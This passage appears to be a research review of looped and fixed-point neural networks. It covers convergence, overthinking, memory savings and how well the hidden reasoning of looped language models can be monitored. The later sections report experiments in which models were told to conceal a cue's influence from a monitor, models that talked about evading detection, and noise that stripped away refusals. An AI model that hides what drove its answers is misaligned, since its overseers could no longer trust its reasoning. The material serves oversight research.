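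The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a small network for puzzles, is not path-independent. It updates two states at different speeds, and its design assumes that they reach fixed points. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that this assumption does not always hold. HRM can also have several fixed points for the same puzzle, some of which correspond to wrong solutions. The paper describes the model as guessing because it usually stops at the first fixed point it reaches, often the one nearest its starting state.

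Right and wrong fixed points both have a residual of zero, so the residual can't be used to tell them apart. Trying several starting states helps only if something else indicates which result to trust, or if the search tends to come closer to a fixed point when the answer is right. *Equilibrium Reasoners* relies on the second condition. It trains a looped model from random starting states and can keep the run with the lowest residual. With up to the equivalent of 40,000 layers, the model reached over 99% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles, compared with 2.6% for explicit networks.

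### Fixed-point reasoners

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use convergence to decide when a puzzle-solving loop should stop. Their model, FPRM, has 7 million weights and stops when the relative residual falls below a tolerance:

r = max |z − f(z; x)| / max |f(z; x)|

The maximum is over all entries of the state. If the residual stops decreasing, the model takes smaller steps by averaging the old state with the new one, as in the damped iteration described earlier.

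In FPRM, unlike in Singh's DEQ, the number of passes increases with difficulty. One task was to combine a sequence of permutations, which takes more steps for longer sequences. After training on sequences of length 32, FPRM solved 98% of those of length 128, and its computation grew smoothly with length. This is good evidence that the passes contribute to the answer.

FPRM solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Movahedi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 91.4% that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report for a small Attractor Model on these puzzles, but got 71.4%, so the puzzle results for Attractor Models are less certain than the table of language results might suggest.

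FPRM can stop without having found a fixed point, because it also stops when its steps become too small. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) shows a puzzle on which this happens. The paper's own model uses probabilities over possible answers as its state, so every pass produces a readable guess, and the residual measures how much that guess is still changing. The guesses show when the model changed its answer but not why, because the change is computed inside a learned block.

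Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, keep each cell's state at length 1, so only its direction can change. In each pass, the model turns the state a fraction λ of the way toward the embedded input and then applies the learned block. Researchers can therefore track each cell with a single number, the angle between its state and its input.

In mazes, walls ended at about 90 degrees, cells on the correct path at 102 and empty cells at 113. Empty cells and path cells have the same input, so the loop must have separated them. But finding the path is the task itself, and the model's output layer reads the solution from the same state. The angles show that the state contains the solution in a simple form, but they don't show how the loop found it.

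On Sudoku, the angles also predicted whether the solution was right. The given digits ended about 52 degrees from their inputs in solved puzzles and 65 degrees in unsolved ones, with almost no overlap across 512 puzzles. A person could use a large angle as a warning that the answer is wrong without understanding the computation. Anyone can check a Sudoku solution against the rules, so the important test would be a task whose answers are hard to check.

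Zela and colleagues also tested path independence directly. They ran a trained model on 32 Sudoku puzzles, with eight starting states for each puzzle, and varied λ. The model's learned value of λ was 0.47.

| Injection strength λ | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The plain iteration did not converge |
| 0.47, as trained | It reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles |
| Above 0.7 | It converged within a few passes, but no longer solved the puzzles |
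| Above 0.8 | All eight starts ended at the same state on every puzzle |

When λ is close to 1, each pass discards almost everything from the previous one and starts again from the input. The fixed point is then close to the result of a single pass, and the model loses the benefit of iterating. Because the researchers changed λ only after training, a model trained with strong injection might do better. Elsewhere, the paper gives a fixed λ of 0.1 for Sudoku, so this test may not apply to the model that produced its main result, 96.6% accuracy.

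### Latent overthinking

Extra passes can also undo correct work. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) calls this latent overthinking and tests the tiny recursive model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM, on Sudoku-Extreme. TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after the equivalent of 468 layers but only 58.1% after 1,872. The paper's own model, InfiLoop, carries forward a weighted summary of its earlier states instead of only the latest one. It kept improving over the same range and reached 90.9%.

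In the first section's one-number example, the state passes through 1 and then 1.5 on its way to 2. If the correct output is 1.5, the network is right after two passes and wrong from then on. Training with exactly two passes would reward this behaviour. With more passes, the answer would eventually stop changing as the state converged, but it would settle at 2, which is wrong.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) traces the problem to work from 2022, which proposed input injection and training the network to continue from intermediate states as remedies. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a related fault in models with 16 passes. The first pass changes the internal state a lot, and later passes mostly move it in a persistent direction. Later passes have little chance of correcting an early mistake. Released language models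 show a version of this fault. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) finds that their last pass is not always the best at predicting the text of a prompt.

### Whether looped models should learn fixed points

Researchers disagree about whether convergence is worth training for. Some use a small, fixed number of passes, as in Ouro, and don't limit how much each pass changes the state. Others train the state to settle and run many more passes. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, argue for fixed points, mainly because they make looped models more efficient.

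Much of the saving is in memory. For every earlier token, a language model stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use in attention. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass. If the state has settled, the sets from late passes are nearly the same, and the last one can replace them all. Doing this barely affects Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapses, as expected from the difference in how well their states converge.

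Models with the same architecture can behave differently depending on how they were trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five passes. When they backpropagated through all five, keeping only the last set raised perplexity by 21%, and running 64 passes raised it by more than 25%. When they backpropagated through only the last two, the increases were at most 3% and 2%. A likely reason is that full backpropagation lets the block learn a five-step procedure in which each pass prepares for the next, while backpropagating through two passes mostly teaches it to improve whatever state it receives.

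In a 1.6-billion-weight model trained with full backpropagation at a fixed depth, keeping only the keys and values from the last pass cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2%. Varying the number of passes during training avoids this drop, but some of the training then goes to depths that nobody will use. Huang and colleagues therefore had the model learn which depths to train at. The resulting model matched the fixed-depth model's average benchmark score with a third of the memory for keys and values.

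These results strongly support using fixed points for efficiency. They do not show that convergence improves reasoning, since the converging model only matched the other one. Blayney and colleagues likewise leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. A loop that settles after ten passes on every problem can't benefit from more passes on harder problems. FPRM avoids this limit on its puzzles by converging more slowly on harder ones. In Huginn, the number of passes before settling also varies between tokens, and a token's position in the text explains little of the variation.

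The same savings make the intermediate passes less informative. Huang and colleagues write that the path matters less near a fixed point, and they demonstrate this by training a smaller network to jump straight to the final state when processing a prompt. This made processing long prompts up to 1.79 times faster but lowered the average benchmark score by 1.0 to 4.5 points. If a network can skip the intermediate passes and still produce nearly the same answer, describing those passes explains only one way of computing it.

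### Convergence and explanation

Once the loop converges, the answer no longer depends on exactly when it stops, and the implicit gradient is valid. But measurements of the final state can't distinguish between computations that share a fixed point. For example, the layers f(z; x) = 0.5z + x and g(z; x) = 2x both have the fixed point 2x, but the first approaches it gradually and the second computes it in one pass.

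To study how a model reaches its answer, researchers need a task whose intermediate steps they know. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a shuffled list of links that join 16 points in a ring. The model had to start at one point, follow a given number of links, and name the point it reached. Training rewarded correct predictions of the text, including the final answer, but provided no labels for the points in between.

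Linear probes recovered the intermediate points from the looped models' states in order. A model with eight passes advanced roughly one link per pass on problems with eight links, while a model with only four passes advanced several links per pass. In an ordinary 32-layer network that solved the task, the probes recovered the intermediate points only in the last few layers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues also replaced the state partway through the loop with the state from a run that had started at a different point in the same ring. In two of three models, a swap after the second pass always made the model finish the other run's route and give its answer. In the third, this did not always happen until the swap came after the sixth pass. The evidence is weaker when the two runs have different rings. A model that had learned a general procedure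 should then continue from the other run's point along its own ring, but only one of five did.

No one has yet found steps this clear in a large looped language model. In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Huginn, whose states settle for almost every token, and found little evidence of a chain of intermediate results. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that linear probes might have revealed more, or that Huginn never learned such a chain because its training varied the number of passes and backpropagated through only the last eight. Their own small models had no input injection and always ran the number of passes used in training.

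## Monitoring large looped language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring software can check these steps for mistakes or misbehaviour. Calculations in the hidden states don't appear in the text, and a looped model does more of them for every token. Its written reasoning could therefore leave out the steps that decided the answer. But looping could also help oversight, because every pass ends at the same point in the network. Researchers can try to decode the state there and follow the answer as it develops.

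### Looped models in use

Researchers have mostly studied looped models with at most 3.5 billion weights. On 23 November 2026, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a looped model with 750 billion. Z.ai says that looping gives it "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once, so each token goes through 106 layers instead of 78 (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Z.ai converted its existing GLM-5 base model to this design through further training.

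Z.ai's only controlled comparison used models with 30 billion weights. The looped version did better on all five benchmarks, including a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 19.2 to 30.4. It also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. According to Z.ai, some of the reasoning moved from the text into the extra pass. That would make the reasoning harder to monitor, but Maier points out that the looped version had about 10% more training computation, which could also have shortened the chains of thought. The full-size model instead tends to write very long stretches of reflection and self-correction, which Z.ai calls "marathon thinking". Z.ai had not released the weights when it announced the model, so outsiders could not inspect the hidden states.

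Three days before GLM-5.4, Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times per token. The company likewise says looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens.

Many people suspect that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped, but this is a rumour (Raschka, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026). Neel Nanda and Rohan Subramani also found in September 2026 that Astra can solve multi-step problems without writing any reasoning. A loop could explain both findings, but so could greater ability, since a more capable model makes fewer errors that it has to correct in writing. Astra therefore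 cannot be used as evidence about looped models unless OpenAI discloses its architecture.

### Written reasoning at different loop depths

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning what led to its answer. Wang and colleagues measured it by adding a cue to each question. In five of their eight tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a fact or preference that the model should take into account. Another language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged the cue and relied on it.

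A model sometimes gets the right answer without the cue, and the score allows for this. Let p₀ be the share of correct answers without the cue, p₁ the share with it, and m the share of correct answers with the cue that the monitor attributes to the cue. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

score = m/R, with a maximum of 1

If a model is right 25% of the time without the cue and always right with it, at least 75% of its correct answers with the cue depend on it, so R is 0.75. A monitor that flags half of all those correct answers scores 0.67.

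The first experiment changed only the number of passes, comparing four, six and eight in the two reasoning versions of Ouro, which normally make four. Some prompts also told the model to conceal the cue's influence, or warned it that a monitor was checking for signs of that influence. The table gives the scores at four and eight passes for the tasks with a guessed answer.

| Task | Ouro size | Ordinary prompt | Told to conceal | Warned of a monitor |
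|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.4B | 75% → 65% | 78% → 42% | 67% → 57% |
| Logic | 2.6B | 73% → 71% | 74% → 58% | 75% → 55% |
| Science | 1.4B | 50% → 33% | 41% → 24% | 46% → 39% |
| Science | 2.6B | 66% → 50% | 52% → 44% | 67% → 48% |
| Engineering | 1.4B | 71% → 64% | 54% → 44% | 62% → 43% |
| Engineering | 2.6B | 56% → 56% | 47% → 43% | 59% → 55% |
| Health | 1.4B | 36% → 59% | 39% → 59% | 53% → 59% |
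| Health | 2.6B | 55% → 62% | 39% → 33% | 36% → 40% |
| Safety | 1.4B | 38% → 31% | 10% → 9% | 39% → 35% |
| Safety | 2.6B | 28% → 38% | 20% → 20% | 33% → 27% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that deeper loops can reduce monitorability on logic, science and engineering when the prompt encourages concealment, but the science scores also fell by 16 or 17 points with an ordinary prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the health scores as relatively stable, though the smaller model's score rose by 20 points when it was told to conceal the cue. Under the same instruction, the larger model's scores on logic, science and engineering rose from four passes to six, then fell at eight. On the three tasks with an added fact or preference, scores stayed near or above 90% throughout.

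Wang and colleagues plot confidence intervals as error bars. An average over the 50 logic questions has a 95% margin of error of roughly up to 14 points either way. The margin may be wider because the scores cover only questions on which the cue helped at all three depths. The drop from 78% to 42% is probably too large to be chance, but a four-point change on engineering could easily be chance.

One logic puzzle gives an example of a lower score. The model had to match five book chapters to five students, and the user offered the solution as a guess. With four passes, the model's reasoning referred to the guess 22 times and openly worked toward it. With six passes it referred to the guess 6 times, mostly as a check, and with eight it never did. More passes could in principle have let the model solve the puzzle without help, but on the logic task as a whole, the smaller model at eight passes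 was right only 13% of the time without the guess, compared with 49% when it had the guess and was told to conceal it. Most of its correct answers with the guess must therefore have depended on it, whether or not its reasoning mentioned it.

Neither accuracy nor reasoning length seems to explain the lower scores. Across 32 combinations of task, model and prompt, changes in monitorability correlated only weakly with changes in accuracy (−0.13, p = 0.49) and in length (0.25, p = 0.17). With so few combinations, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

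A bigger limitation is that Ouro was trained with four passes, and its hidden states drift when it runs for more. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves beyond its training depth. A model trained with eight passes might produce different reasoning.

The second experiment compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs all 22 of its layers twice, with six ordinary models that had a similar number of weights, layers or layer applications.

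| Prompt | Nanbeige, average score | Six ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 66% to 77% |
| Told to conceal | 79% | 66% to 79% |
| Warned of a monitor | 95% | 79% to 93% |

The looped model was at least as monitorable as nearly all the others. The warning about a monitor raised every model's average score, probably because the models discussed in their chain of thought how to avoid detection. The comparison can't isolate the effect of looping, because it includes only one looped model and the models also differ in their training data and methods. But it shows that a model can run its layers twice and still write reasoning that a monitor can use. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and colleagues that, according to its title, reports the opposite for one setting, where deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable.

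### Reading the hidden states

If the written reasoning leaves something out, a monitor can try to read the hidden states. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state h. The output layer has a vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's score is

score = u · norm(h)

where norm rescales the state to a standard size. The lens then lists the tokens with the highest scores.

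The lens can miss information that the output layer doesn't use. Suppose the rescaled state is (3, 1, 5) and the output layer has the vector (1, 0, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1, 0) for "no". The scores are 3 and 1, so the lens shows "yes" whatever the third number is. The next pass might use that third number to change the answer to "no". The lens can also show a word that doesn't affect the reasoning, because later layers may not use it or may overwrite it.

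Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, shows how much the lens can miss. The study trained a looped model with 30 million weights on 2,000 invented facts, then tested it on new questions that required chaining up to ten of those facts. The correct answer reached the top of the lens's list on 334 of 340 questions, and took more passes to do so for longer chains. But the intermediate results never became readable at any pass, even though the model must have combined the facts somehow.

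The lens can also make a state look finished while it is still changing. In Lam-Muir's model, the state kept moving after the answer appeared, but about 96% of that movement (measured in squared length) only made the state longer or shorter. The rescaling removes changes in length before the output layer computes its scores.

Given these results, we can conclude less from Lu and colleagues' failure to find a clear hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They used the logit lens and a variant that first runs the state through the layers after the loop. The readings oscillated and depended on which layer of the loop the state came from. Huginn may store its steps in a form that neither lens can decode.

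In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026), Paweł Olszowiec and colleagues at the Samsung AI Center in Warsaw avoid part of the problem by reading the state only at the end of each pass, where the output layer normally receives it. This is an advantage over the usual logit lens, but an early state may still contain information that only the next pass can use.

Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight models from four families. Ouro and LoopUS have no input injection, so the input enters only as the starting state. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo start from random noise and receive the input on every pass. For each model, the researchers measured whether the state settles, when each token prediction becomes fixed, which pass predicts text best, whether the attention heads change roles, and how noise affects the loop.

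In six of the eight models, the most likely token never changed after the first pass for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. In Huginn, this was true of only 33% of tokens, and it took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. The models switched tokens about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones, so a monitor can't use the number of switches to tell when a problem is difficult for a model. The averages also include many routine words. The few tokens that determine the answer matter most for monitoring, and they might take longer to settle.

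Reading only the last pass can miss a correct prediction. For 3% to 11% of the tokens in the prompts, an earlier pass predicted the next token correctly and the last pass did not. A majority vote over the passes did not recover these predictions. In the two reasoning versions of Ouro, later passes changed more predictions from right to wrong than from wrong to right. However, this test measures how well a model predicts the wording of a prompt, and a model tuned for reasoning may get worse at that without getting worse at solving problems.

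The attention heads mostly kept their roles from pass to pass. If this holds generally, researchers can study a head once instead of separately for every pass. But the measurements cover only the last layer of each loop. They show where a head attends and how widely, not what information it copies, so a head could attend to the same words on every pass and extract something different each time.

Monitors can also learn to recognise a particular behaviour from the hidden states, without translating them into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this on models that replace written reasoning with a few hidden states, each used as the next input. These models pose the same problem for monitors as looped models do, although they are not looped in the sense used here.

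The monitors had to detect whether a hint in the question had changed the model's answer. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations as it answered was the most consistent monitor, whether or not the model reasoned in words. Monitors that read the text did equally well on mathematics when the model wrote out its steps, because the steps often failed to support the answer. For example, the mismatch is easy to spot if the written calculation leads to 50 but the model answers 60, as the hint suggested. On general-knowledge questions, many lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so the text contained less evidence of the hint's influence. Text monitors still did worse than the classifier on these questions, even when the hidden states were translated into words.

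Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. The models had only about a billion weights, and further training had made them rely on hints. The classifier also needed labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer would not have for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

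### Noise in the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues set out to test whether looped models remain stable when the prompt changes. They added random noise to the loop's starting state, rather than rewording any prompts, and compared the new answers with the originals.

The models that read the input only once were fragile. When the noise was twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B refused only 25% of the safety prompts, down from 73%. This usually didn't help an attacker. Of 73 answers that stayed on topic but no longer contained a refusal, 12 carried out the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 started reasoning without reaching an answer. When the noise was four times as large as the state, Ouro and LoopUS wrote broken or unrelated text.

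Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo still wrote fluent, relevant answers about as often as before when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. But the test was much easier for them than for Ouro, whose starting state is the prompt. Their starting state is random anyway, and the noise didn't affect the copy of the input that they receive on every pass. As with a DEQ, recovering from a disturbed state doesn't show that a model resists changes to its input. A fair comparison would require adding noise to that copy of the input, or changing the words of the prompt for all eight models.

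The results also can't show that re-reading the input protects refusals. Without noise, Huginn refused only 7% of the safety prompts, and Parcae and Rec-OLMo refused about 1%, so there were few refusals for noise to remove. Huginn's average refusal rate stayed stable, but individual answers changed. At the two highest noise levels, 14 of 90 refusals disappeared and 15 new ones appeared on other prompts.

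Olszowiec and colleagues write that the models that re-read the input behave exactly like fixed-point solvers, because their loops shrink the difference between noisy and clean runs. The difference shrank only slightly, and by the last pass it was still 93% to 97% of its first-pass size in Huginn and 97% to 98% in Parcae. If each pass halved the difference, less than 1% would remain after eight passes. These figures don't prove that the loops converge slowly, because the measurement averages over the tokens of the answers and, once the two answers diverge, compares states from different texts.

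### Two passes and fixed points

GLM-5.4 stops after two passes, whether or not its state has settled. Researchers would need the weights to run its loop for longer and measure the residual, which would show how close it comes to a fixed point.

The two passes also have different roles. In early versions, the state grew from pass to pass until the later layers received inputs unlike any they had been trained on, so Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of each update enters the state. According to Maier, the first pass now makes limited changes and the second writes its full update. To save memory, the second pass reuses most of the first pass's stored information about earlier tokens and stores its own only for the latest 128 tokens. Unlike an equilibrium layer, the model therefore doesn't repeat a single operation. The proofs about fixed points don't apply to GLM-5.4, and its success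 or failure under attack would be weak evidence about DEQs.

Large looped models can still help show whether extra hidden computation makes written reasoning less informative, a question that matters for fixed-point designs. So far, the direct evidence comes from Ouro, run past its training depth, and Nanbeige, run with two passes. Huginn would be a better model to test because its states settle, but when Wang and colleagues tried it, it rarely made meaningful use of the cues and did not reliably follow the instructions to conceal them. A useful test would need a model whose states settle and that reasons well enough to use the cues it is told to conceal.
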